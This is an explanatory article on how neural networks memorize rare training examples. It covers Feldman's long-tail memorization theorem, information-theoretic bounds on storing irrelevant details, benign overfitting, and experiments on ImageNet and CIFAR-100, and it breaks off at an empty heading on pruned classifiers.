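# How neural networks allocate capacity to rare inputs and memorized examples

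## What do memorization, rare features and capacity mean?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. In most collections of examples, a few kinds of input appear constantly and a great many appear only once or twice. A network of fixed size has to handle both. Researchers study how much of a network's performance depends on general patterns, how much depends on single examples that it has in effect stored, and what the network gives up to store them. "Memorization" has at least three technical meanings and "capacity" has about as many, so some apparent disagreements in the literature arise because people are measuring different things.

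### One photograph of a bird

A classifier that sorts photographs of birds by species might be trained on thousands of photographs of mallards and one of a boat-billed heron, and label the heron correctly after training. The photograph enters the network as a list of pixel values and passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The last layer gives a probability for each species. The weights are parameters, which stay the same for every photograph after training. The numbers that the neurons produce for a particular photograph are its activations.

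The loss is a number that measures how far those probabilities are from the right answer. Training goes through the training set many times, adjusting all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Training accuracy is the share of training photographs that the network labels correctly afterward. Test accuracy is the same share for photographs it never trained on, and the generalization gap is the difference between the two. Labeling the heron correctly raises training accuracy but doesn't show whether the network would recognize a second heron.

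In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Van Horn and Perona (2017) took a network trained on general photographs and trained it further on pictures from eBird, a site where birdwatchers record sightings. The network reached 71.5% test accuracy when it had 100 pictures of each of 1,000 species, but 33.2% when it had 10 of each. Adding pictures of a few common species barely improved accuracy on the rare ones.

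### The long tail

Zipf's law is the usual idealization of lopsided data. Under this law, the frequency of a kind of input is proportional to 1/rank, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. The table applies the law to 50,000 kinds of input and a training set of 50,000 examples.

| Rank of the kind | Share of all data | Expected examples in the training set | Chance of exactly one example |
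|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 4,387 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.88% | 439 | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.088% | 44 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0088% | 4.4 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.00088% | 0.44 | 28% |
| 50,000 | 0.00018% | 0.09 | 8% |

Each kind near the bottom makes up little of the data, but the kinds beyond rank 1,000, known as the long tail, together make up about a third of it. Real data follow Zipf's law only roughly. In the full eBird collection of nearly three million images, Van Horn and Perona found a curve flatter than Zipf's among the common species and steeper among the rare ones.

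In the theory of memorization, the "kinds" are usually finer than the classes a network must tell apart. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar inputs. Photos of a species in foliage might form one subpopulation, and photos of the same species against the sky another. Subpopulations are hard to count in real data because they depend on which inputs the learning algorithm treats as alike, and they need not match any category a person would name. A singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation. For the Zipf distribution in the table, Feldman puts the expected share of singletons at about 17% of the training set, or about 8,500 examples.

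*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a survey (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), divides rare examples into those from rare classes, atypical but valid examples within a class, and noise such as wrong labels. The heron belongs to a rare class, a mallard photographed from directly below is atypical, and a mallard labelled "heron" is noise. Any of the three kinds can be a singleton.

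### Label memorization

Suppose the network gets the heron right. Did it need that photograph to do so? Feldman turned the question into a score. Let S be the training set, A the training procedure, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) the example with its label. Then

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where h is a trained network and S with the superscript \i is the training set without that one example. The probabilities run over the randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If 95 of 100 networks trained with the heron photograph label it correctly, and 20 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed constant, for instance 0.5. The cut-off is a convention.

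Only the first term measures fit. A network might classify a typical mallard photograph correctly in 99% of runs that train on it and 98% of runs that don't. The network fits the mallard better than the heron, but the mallard's score is only 0.01 because the network can learn the same thing from thousands of other mallard photographs. An unusual photograph that the network classifies correctly in 60% of runs with it and 5% without it scores 0.55, so it counts as memorized even though the fit is poor. The score can't be computed from a single trained network because it describes the training procedure and the dataset together.

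Feldman also proved that the average score over the training set equals the generalization gap, in expectation and up to a negligible term. A procedure with 100% training accuracy and 80% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.20. The average would be the same if a fifth of the examples scored near 1 and the rest near 0, or if every example scored 0.20.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. By Feldman's identity, the average memorization score on CIFAR-10 is about 0.90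 for the random labels and about 0.14 for the true ones. On ImageNet, another network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

The result surprised people because the classical account attributed good test performance to the simplicity of the functions a network can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks generalize well on natural data although their model class is not simple, even in an effective sense. The experiment shows how much a network can store when the labels follow no pattern. The drop from 0.90 to 0.14 suggests that it stores far less when they do.

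### Verbatim memorization and memorization in bits

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of a label such as a species, and most studies of them test whether a model can reproduce a training passage. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses a common test for verbatim memorization, which gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it produces the ending exactly. A model often learns a fact even though it fails this test on every document that contains the fact.

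A model that outputs a sequence exactly has not necessarily memorized it. Many models can count from 1 to 1,000 without having trained on that list, as Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. A model may also complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) give that example in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. Their test counts a sequence as memorized only if its ending is much more probable after its own beginning than after randomly chosen beginnings. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the older kind of test had labelled memorized failed this test.

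A language model can sometimes reproduce the ending of a passage it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as endings from its training data. A claim of verbatim memorization therefore needs evidence that the model produced the text because it was trained on that passage. Extraction, which means recovering memorized passages by prompting, is narrower than memorization, since a model can retain a passage that no practical prompt brings out.

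*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measures memorization in bits. A model that assigns a text probability p can compress it to about −log₂ p bits. The paper takes the text's compressed length using a reference model, which represents general knowledge, and subtracts its compressed length when the trained model is also available. If the reference model assigns a passage probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model assigns it 2⁻⁶⁰, the trained model holds 140 bits about that passage beyond general knowledge.

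One of their examples is a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A reference model that can do the arithmetic can encode those digits in almost no bits, so hardly any of the answer counts as memorized, even if the trained model recites all of it. Unlike Feldman's score, this measure requires no retraining, only the finished model and a reference model.

Labels can also be measured in bits. A random label from ten classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carry about 166,000 bits in total. A network must store all of these bits to reproduce the labels with full confidence. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the storage of random labels in this way.

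The same text can count as memorized under one definition and not under another. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied Feldman's score to documents, using the share of tokens predicted correctly in place of the correct label. They trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of a collection of news articles, and compared the models trained on a given document with those that weren't. An article beginning "Investors in Digital Realty Trust", one of many nearly identical pieces about stock options, scored 0.036 because models trained without it could learn the same wording from the others. A rare announcement in all capitals scored 0.65.

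Tests based on reproduction show the opposite tendency, finding more memorization the more often a text repeats. They tend to flag texts like the options article, which can therefore count as memorized verbatim even though its leave-one-out score is near zero. The announcement's high score doesn't show that a model could recite it, because the models were given the true preceding text when predicting each token.

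Measures of memorization can disagree even within a single training setup. Ghosh and colleagues trained a language model on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings of different frequencies. When they counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorized the most frequent string at epoch 6 (the sixth pass through the data) and the other two at epochs 10 and 12. When they instead compared each string's loss with that of a model trained without it, the order reversed. Whether networks memorize frequent examples first therefore depends on how memorization is measured.

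### What "dedicated capacity" can mean

Setting capacity aside for the heron could mean that some neuron or set of weights serves only the heron. Deleting it would then make the network stop recognizing the heron but still recognize the mallards. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, describes experiments that give evidence against this, at least for language models. In those experiments, verbatim memorization could not be attributed to specific weights alone and was closely tied to general language ability.

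A second reading concerns directions. The activations of a layer with 100 neurons are a point in a space of 100 dimensions, and a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, usually corresponds to a direction in that space. A rare feature is one that few inputs contain. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension it receives:

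$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where Wᵢ is the vector that represents the feature and the sum runs over all features, including i. If Wᵢ is at right angles to every other feature vector, the denominator equals the numerator and the capacity is 1. Three vectors of equal length spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane get 2/3 each, so three features share two dimensions. A feature that the network ignores gets 0. Storing more features than there are dimensions, with overlapping directions, is superposition.

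A feature can have its own direction without having its own neuron. For example, two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Each feature then has full capacity, but both neurons respond to both features.

The third meaning of capacity is a share of the stored bits. If a network would otherwise have to guess evenly among 1,000 species, storing the heron's label takes about ten bits. This figure doesn't show where the bits are stored. They may sit in a few weights or be spread thinly across millions that the network also uses for the mallards, so a network can memorize the heron in Feldman's sense without giving it a neuron or a direction of its own.

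## Why might accurate learning require memorizing rare examples?

Memorizing the label of one heron photograph improves a network's accuracy only if similar photographs turn up later. Feldman argues that memorization helps because a learning algorithm usually can't tell, during training, which rare examples will be useful. Skipping the useful ones would lower its accuracy, while memorizing the others does little or no harm.

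### Feldman's argument

The argument has three premises. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation in advance. It can't infer a rare subpopulation's label from the rest of the data, so it needs an example from that subpopulation. One example isn't enough to determine whether its subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, or is far rarer.

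A subpopulation with a frequency of 1/n supplies about one in every n future inputs, so labeling it correctly lowers the error rate by up to 1/n. A long-tailed dataset can contain thousands of such subpopulations. A subpopulation with a frequency of 1/n² will probably never appear again.

Feldman illustrates the problem with a distribution that has only two frequencies. For a training set of 1,000 examples, it has 500 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a thousand and 500,000 with a frequency of one in a million, so each group supplies half the data. The training set then contains about 184 singletons (examples that are the only one from their subpopulation) from the more common group and about 500 from the rarer one. Without the frequencies, the two kinds of singleton can't be distinguished, and each of the 684 has a 27% chance of being worth memorizing. An algorithm given the frequencies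 could ignore the 500 from the rarer group and lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. An algorithm that lacks them and gets half of its training examples wrong has an error rate more than 13 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

The best policy is therefore to memorize all the rare examples. This conclusion depends on unlimited storage, which Feldman's model assumes, because memorizing a useless example then takes no room from a useful one.

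### The theorem

Feldman's theorem puts a price on every singleton that the algorithm leaves unfitted, meaning that the trained model still gets its label wrong:

$$\text{err}(A)\;\ge\;\text{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{number of unfitted singletons}].$$

Here err(A) is the expected error of algorithm A on new data. The term opt is the lowest error that any algorithm could reach with n examples and no advance knowledge of the frequencies. It is well above zero when the training set misses many subpopulations altogether. The price per singleton is

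$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]},$$

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The expression α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that one particular training example comes from this subpopulation and the other n − 1 don't. The numerator contains one more factor of α, for the chance that a new test input comes from it too. So τ₁ is the probability that a new input belongs to a given subpopulation if exactly one training example did. In the two-frequency example, it is about 0.27/n.

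The proof uses the model's assumption that frequencies and labels are drawn independently. Labels therefore carry no information about frequencies, and every subpopulation seen once has the same expected frequency, τ₁. A wrong prediction on one of these subpopulations adds τ₁ to the expected error, and correcting it doesn't make any other prediction worse. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations seen twice, three times and so on.

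The inequality is about fitting and holds even if the labels follow a simple rule. It implies memorization only if rare labels are unpredictable, because a network can fit an unpredictable label only by memorizing it.

### The cost on Zipf data

In the earlier Zipf example, singletons make up about 17% of the 50,000 training examples. Feldman calculates that each singleton left unfitted adds about 0.47/n to the expected error. An algorithm that doesn't fit singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15% with ten balanced classes.

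Feldman gives the 7% without the intermediate step, which can be reconstructed as follows. Blind guesses among ten classes are right one time in ten, so nine-tenths of the singletons are misclassified, and 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07. With two classes, guesses are right half the time, and 0.17 × 0.5 × 0.47 ≈ 0.04, which matches the 4% Feldman reports.

The benefit of fitting singletons is very uneven. Under the same Zipf curve, about 37% of them come from subpopulations with fewer than 0.2 expected training examples each, but fitting all of these provides only about a tenth of the gain. An algorithm that could identify these singletons could skip them and lose less than one percentage point.

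The cost also depends on how much data there is for each subpopulation. Feldman considers an algorithm whose memorization scores never exceed 0.5, again with Zipf frequencies and ten classes:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1% |

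If a dataset combines a group of 50,000 examples with an equally varied group of 10,000, the same limit on memorization reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. Feldman uses this to explain why compressing a model, or training it with formal privacy guarantees, tends to reduce accuracy most on less common groups.

Having many singletons doesn't by itself make memorization necessary. If every frequency in the tail is below 1/(2n²), far below 1/n, then leaving all the singletons unfitted adds at most 1/n to the generalization error.

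### Photographs and wrong labels

New photographs almost never match old ones pixel for pixel, so classifying a training photograph correctly doesn't by itself improve test accuracy. A classifier altered to give wrong answers on only its training images would have the same error on new images. Fitting a rare photograph, such as one of a heron, helps only if the network's prediction for it carries over to other photographs in the same subpopulation.

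Feldman calls this carry-over "coupling" and measures it with a number λ₁ between 0 and 1. The definition requires that the distribution of predictions on a singleton differ from the distribution on a random member of its subpopulation by at most 1 − λ₁ in total variation distance. Each unfitted singleton then adds λ₁τ₁ to the expected error. With λ₁ = 0.5, the added error in the Zipf example drops from 0.47/n to about 0.24/n.

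A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, has λ₁ = 1 if the subpopulations form tight, well-separated clusters. Feldman also proves strong coupling for certain linear classifiers in very high dimensions. The argument extends to deep networks by analogy, because their last layer shares some properties with both methods.

Wrong labels similarly change how much expected error results from not fitting a singleton. Let κ be the probability that a singleton's observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative, given all the data. Not fitting the singleton then adds κτ₁ to the expected error. If a dataset with ten classes has 20% of its labels replaced by random ones, a singleton's label is correct with probability 0.82 and each alternative has probability 0.02, so κ is 0.8. The algorithm should fit all the singletons, including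 the mislabeled ones, because it can't tell which they are. But if a mallard is labeled "heron", the algorithm can detect the mistake from thousands of other mallards, so memorizing that label is unnecessary and can do harm.

Li and colleagues object that long-tail theory groups rare but valid examples with errors, although the two affect fairness, robustness and privacy differently. This is a fair objection to how people apply the theory, but not to the theorem itself, which describes an algorithm that can't tell the two apart. If a second annotator checks the doubtful labels, both κ and the conclusion change.

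### How well do the premises hold?

Real inputs sometimes contain hints about how common similar inputs are. For example, a system with some knowledge of photography could recognize that a photograph of the inside of a lens cap is unlikely to be worth memorizing. Feldman's theorem assumes there are no such hints, so it probably overstates how many useless examples a good learner has to memorize, though the theory doesn't estimate by how much.

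The premise that rare labels are unpredictable is more contentious. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, describe it as an assumption that one subpopulation gives little or no information about the labels of the others. Whether that's reasonable depends on the labels. A network can't learn the name "boat-billed heron" from photographs of mallards, however many it sees. But if the task is only to separate birds from airplanes, a network that has seen many other birds will probably classify the heron correctly without having trained on one. Feldman adds that a label may also be unpredictable because the true rule is too complex to infer from n examples, or because the rule is simple but no practical algorithm can find it.

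Inputs also share features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model in which each input contains a few common or rare features and the target is their weighted sum plus noise. Most training inputs contain at most one rare feature. Once an algorithm has learned the weights of the common features, it can in effect subtract their contribution, leaving the rare feature's weight plus the noise in that example. One example is therefore enough for a usable estimate of that weight. In the simplest form of the result, combining t such features in one input adds at most tσ² to the error, where σ² is the noise variance, even if those features never occurred together in training.

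They then tried this with neural networks that add up the values of three images of handwritten digits. Some training inputs also included characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and each kind of character appeared exactly once. Networks that processed the images separately before adding could handle new inputs with two Omniglot characters if they had memorized the training data. Networks did much worse if a strong penalty on large weights had prevented memorization, or if they processed the three images as a single input.

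If every combination counts as a subpopulation, Feldman's premise fails here, because the answer for an unseen combination follows from its characters. But the value of a character that appears only once can't be inferred from the rest of the data, so the premise holds for individual characters. Memorizing one character can then help with every combination that contains it, so memorizing it is more valuable than its own frequency suggests. Zhou and colleagues' result doesn't show that memorization is necessary, because it bounds the error of one method and doesn't rule out others.

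Experiments are needed to determine how often the theory's premises hold in natural data. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, tests the theory on image datasets. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that suppressing memorization hurts performance on image classes with few training examples and has mixed effects on other classes.

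### Memorizing whole examples

Feldman's theorem is about memorizing labels, which take only a few bits each, so it doesn't explain why language models sometimes retain whole passages, including phone numbers. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) prove that in some tasks an accurate model must retain much of the information in its singletons, including irrelevant details.

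One of their tasks is to identify which cluster a new string of d bits belongs to. Each cluster fixes the bits at a small random set of positions, and the other bits are independently random in each example. Suppose there are 1,000 clusters, each string has 10,000 bits, and each cluster fixes 500 of them. Two strings from different clusters agree at about 5,000 positions, with a standard deviation of 50. Two strings from the same cluster agree at about 5,250. With one example per cluster, an algorithm can usually label a new string by finding the stored example that agrees with it most.

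Storing just the 500 fixed positions would be enough, but a single example doesn't show which positions they are, so the algorithm needs to store the irrelevant bits too. If it kept only a random quarter of each example, the correct cluster's lead would shrink from five standard deviations to two and a half, and about six of the 999 wrong clusters would typically match the new string better than the right one.

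Brown and colleagues prove that no cleverer compression gets around this. They turn the task into a game in which Alice sees one example from each of k clusters and sends Bob a message, and Bob has to name the cluster of a new string. For Bob to do nearly as well as possible, the message has to carry on the order of k·d bits of information about Alice's examples. When there are about as many clusters as training examples, roughly 37% of the examples are singletons, so k is proportional to n. The result for the whole learning problem is

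$$I(X;M\mid P)=\Omega(nd),$$

where X is the training set, M the trained model and P the true data distribution. The left side measures how much the model reveals about the training set to someone who already knows P, and so already knows which positions each cluster fixes. What remains is information about the coin flips. The right side means at least a constant fraction of n·d bits, and n·d bits is the size of the whole training set. The bound applies to any learning algorithm and any kind of model.

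The other task resembles text prediction. Each subpopulation has a hidden reference string. An example is a prefix of that string with some bits flipped, and the model has to predict the next bit. A new example may stop anywhere, so the model might need any of the stored bits. The bound is stronger here, requiring the model to retain almost all the information in the singletons as its accuracy approaches the optimum.

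Brown and colleagues showed that memorized information can be extracted from small models, which a bound on information alone doesn't establish. They trained logistic regression and neural network classifiers on artificial clusters, then recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits on average just by querying the trained models.

The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the results to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the algorithm can't tell which is which. That seems plausible for much of the text on the web, but they haven't proved it.

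### How more data changes the requirement

These bounds apply when data is limited. With many examples of each cluster, the model can identify the fixed positions and discard the rest. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, point out that with k clusters, increasing the training set from about k examples to k log k eliminates nearly all the singletons. The bound from Brown and colleagues then becomes useless, although memorization may still be necessary.

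They analyze the simpler task of deciding whether a point comes from a particular cluster or from the background, given m examples of the cluster. If the clusters are Gaussian (bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions), an accurate model has to memorize at least about d/m bits about its examples beyond what it learns about the cluster itself. For the binary clusters of Brown and colleagues, the requirement is about d/2²ᵐ bits. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, going from one example to five reduces the requirement by a factor of 5 in the Gaussian case and 256 in the binary case.

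The requirement falls so fast in the binary case because values at irrelevant positions are random and five examples rarely all agree, so the algorithm can soon drop most of those positions. In a Gaussian cluster, every coordinate carries a little signal, and averaging more examples removes the noise only gradually.

The proof formalizes how loosely one example relates to another. To classify a new point accurately, a model needs a fixed amount of information about it, on the order of one bit, which must all come from the training examples. With one example of a Gaussian cluster, at most about 1/d of what the model retains about that example bears on the new point, so it must retain about d bits. Feldman and colleagues chose clusters so diffuse that a single example is barely enough for accurate classification. For tighter clusters, where examples resemble each other more, their method gives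 a lower requirement.

They also extend the bound to mixtures of many clusters, where each cluster contributes according to its number of examples. With about log k examples per cluster, the total for Gaussian clusters is still on the order of n·d bits, up to logarithmic factors, so memorization can be necessary even when no cluster has only a single example. The bound also implies that collecting more examples of rare kinds can reduce memorization without lowering accuracy, and for the Gaussian task this is the only way to do so.

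### Benign overfitting

Other theoretical work shows that a model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) analyzes linear models with more parameters than training examples. Many settings of the parameters then fit the data exactly, and the paper studies the one with the smallest norm, a measure of the overall size of the parameters. This solution can predict almost as well as possible despite fitting the noise, but only if the directions in parameter space that hardly matter for prediction far outnumber the examples, so that the fit can absorb the noise there.

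Researchers call this benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that it can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data, even with the same well-studied norm.

Research on benign overfitting shows that memorizing noise can be harmless, which is a weaker claim than Feldman's. Feldman notes that the problems in this literature also have solutions that predict at least as well without fitting the training data perfectly. An engineer could use one of these to avoid memorization without losing accuracy. But on Feldman's long-tailed data, avoiding memorization raises the error of any algorithm.

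Earlier theory of two-layer networks predicted that overfitting becomes harmful once the noise specific to each example passes a threshold. This conflicts with evidence that memorization helps on long-tailed data. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) allows the noise to differ between classes, and in that model memorizing long-tailed data improves performance.

Memorization can be necessary even without a long tail. Cheng and colleagues study linear regression with more parameters than examples and define memorization as training error below the level of the noise in the labels. When the noise variance σ² is small, the best possible predictions require a training error of order σ⁴. With twice as many parameters as examples and σ² = 0.01, their formula gives a limit of about 0.0002, roughly one-fiftieth of the noise variance. Above this limit, prediction error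 grows in proportion to training error. The optimal method in their setting is ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters and stops slightly short of a perfect fit.

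## Do memorized examples help on rare test cases in practice?

Memorized examples do help on rare test cases in image classification, though the measured gain is only a few percentage points of accuracy. The main evidence comes from *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, in which Feldman and Zhang looked for test images that a network is much more likely to classify correctly if it trained on one particular similar image. Other researchers have removed capacity or memorization from a network and checked whether accuracy falls most on rare inputs.

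### Estimating every score at once

Computing Feldman's memorization score directly requires removing each example in turn and retraining many times without it. Estimating one example's score with standard deviation σ takes about 1/σ² training runs, so a dataset of 50,000 examples needs about five million runs for σ = 0.1.

Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the training set. About 70% of the networks then train on any given image and the other 30% don't, which gives an estimate of its score:

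$$\widetilde{\text{mem}}(i)=\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\in I_k]-\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\notin I_k],$$

where hₖ is the k-th network and Iₖ is its random subset. Every network contributes to every image's score, so the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the dataset. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). With 2,000 networks, about 1,400 trained on a given image and 600 didn't, so the standard error is at most about 0.024. This was still expensive, since a single ImageNet network took about 50 hours on eight GPUs.

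The result differs slightly from the exact score because each network trains on less data. Suppose two training photographs are near-copies, and a network gets both right if it trained on either. The exact score of each is zero, because removing one leaves the other. With random subsets, the other copy is missing 30% of the time, so each scores about 0.3.

The same networks can be used to measure the influence of a training image on a test image. This influence is the accuracy on the test image among networks that trained on the training image, minus the accuracy among networks that didn't.

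### What the experiments found

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. Most randomly chosen images are easy and contribute little. The high-scoring images are a mix of atypical ones, which can help, and ambiguous or mislabeled ones, which mostly can't.

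Li and colleagues complain that research on memorization groups valid rare examples with errors. Their complaint applies to this comparison, but much less to the influence scores, since a mislabeled photograph rarely helps a network label a test image correctly. Feldman and Zhang selected pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

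| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The last row matters most to the theory. Feldman's case for memorizing useless examples depends on some lone images being useful, because an algorithm can't tell those images from outliers or mistakes.

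The count of 1,298 is more informative than the proportion of 89%, which is high partly because of the method. Suppose a network gets a test image right if it trained on at least one of k similar images. Each of those images then has an influence of 0.3ᵏ⁻¹, which is 0.3 for two images but only 0.09 for three. The cutoff of 0.15 therefore tends to exclude groups of three or more, which raises the proportion of lone images.

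A retraining experiment on CIFAR-100 gives stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in the high-influence pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and trained 100 new networks. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so nearly all the benefit of the removed images went to the test images identified by the influence scores. If the same average drop applied to the 1,462 ImageNet test images, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.8 points.

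MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, and they vary little. The theory predicts that memorization hardly matters there, which fits the 33 test images found. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained just its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The earlier layers had already placed the unusual images near others of their class, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training made little difference. Most of the memorization must therefore happen before the last layer.

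### Near-duplicates, thresholds and training recipes

Memorized examples can help on test images that nearly duplicate them, such as another shot of the same heron taken a second later. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) points out that testing on such near-duplicates checks memorization more than generalization. In *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019), Barz and Denzler found 891 duplicates of CIFAR-100 test images in the training set. One network's error rate was 2.9% on the duplicated test images and 26.1% on the full test set.

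ImageNet has duplicates too. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) lists 831 training images that exactly match a test image but have a different label, along with many near-duplicates from the same scene or photo shoot. The near-duplicates can inflate the count of high-influence pairs, but the 831 images can't, because both images in such a pair must have the same label.

Feldman and Zhang acknowledge that influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the influences they found were below 0.4, and most of those pairs of training and test images looked very similar but didn't come from the same set of photographs. They judged this by eye, and they don't report how many of the 888 CIFAR-100 test images have known duplicates. Duplicates probably explain part of the CIFAR-100 result, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

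The thresholds are a smaller concern. The ImageNet threshold, an influence of 0.15, is about six standard errors, so chance alone would produce almost no pairs even among the 64 million same-class pairs. Chance does affect which pairs near the threshold qualify. Two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 runs yielded 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs from each also appeared in the other.

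The number of memorized images depends more heavily on the training recipe. Networks fit almost all their training images, so an image's memorization score is roughly the error rate on that image among networks that didn't train on it. A recipe that generalizes better lowers these scores. Feldman and Zhang's networks reached about 73% accuracy on ImageNet, which was below the state of the art even in 2020. Different architectures with similar accuracy largely agreed on which CIFAR-100 images were memorized. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reports that scores also vary with the number of classes and dataset size. The 32% figure for ImageNet is therefore specific to one setup.

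Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss curves around each training image, averaged over training. This takes less compute than estimating memorization directly, and the results closely matched the published memorization scores, which supports their ranking of individual images. The images with the highest curvature included duplicates with conflicting labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing.

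### Suppressing memorization directly

Marlon Becker and colleagues measured memorization differently in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image an additional random label and trained a small extra output layer to predict it from the network's final activations. The extra layer can succeed only if those activations identify individual images. On ImageNet, it got about 70% of the random labels right. They then penalized the rest of the network whenever the extra layer succeeded, which pushed the network to discard details specific to one image.

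The penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100. The drop was smaller on a version of the test set with the duplicates replaced, so Becker and colleagues attribute at least part of it to duplicates. On a deliberately unbalanced version of ImageNet, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Both results are consistent with the long-tail theory.

On the full ImageNet dataset, however, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 3.4-point loss from removing memorized images, because removing an image also removes whatever general information it contains, while the penalty keeps the image and changes what the network retains about it. The penalty also acted only on the final activations, and the random labels became easier to predict from several earlier layers, so some of the memorization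 had moved to those layers instead of disappearing.

The improvement disappeared when Becker and colleagues trained on small fractions of ImageNet. They conclude that memorization helps when the data cover a class poorly and can hurt when coverage is good or labels are wrong. This conclusion is compatible with Feldman's theorem.

Their measure correlates only weakly with Feldman's across individual images (0.08 on CIFAR-100). They argue that Feldman's score measures whether a network can generalize to an image from the rest of the data. That is nearly true by definition, because networks fit their training images so well. But it also makes the score useful for testing the theory, which is about labels that can't be inferred from the rest of the data.

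### Pruned image classifiers

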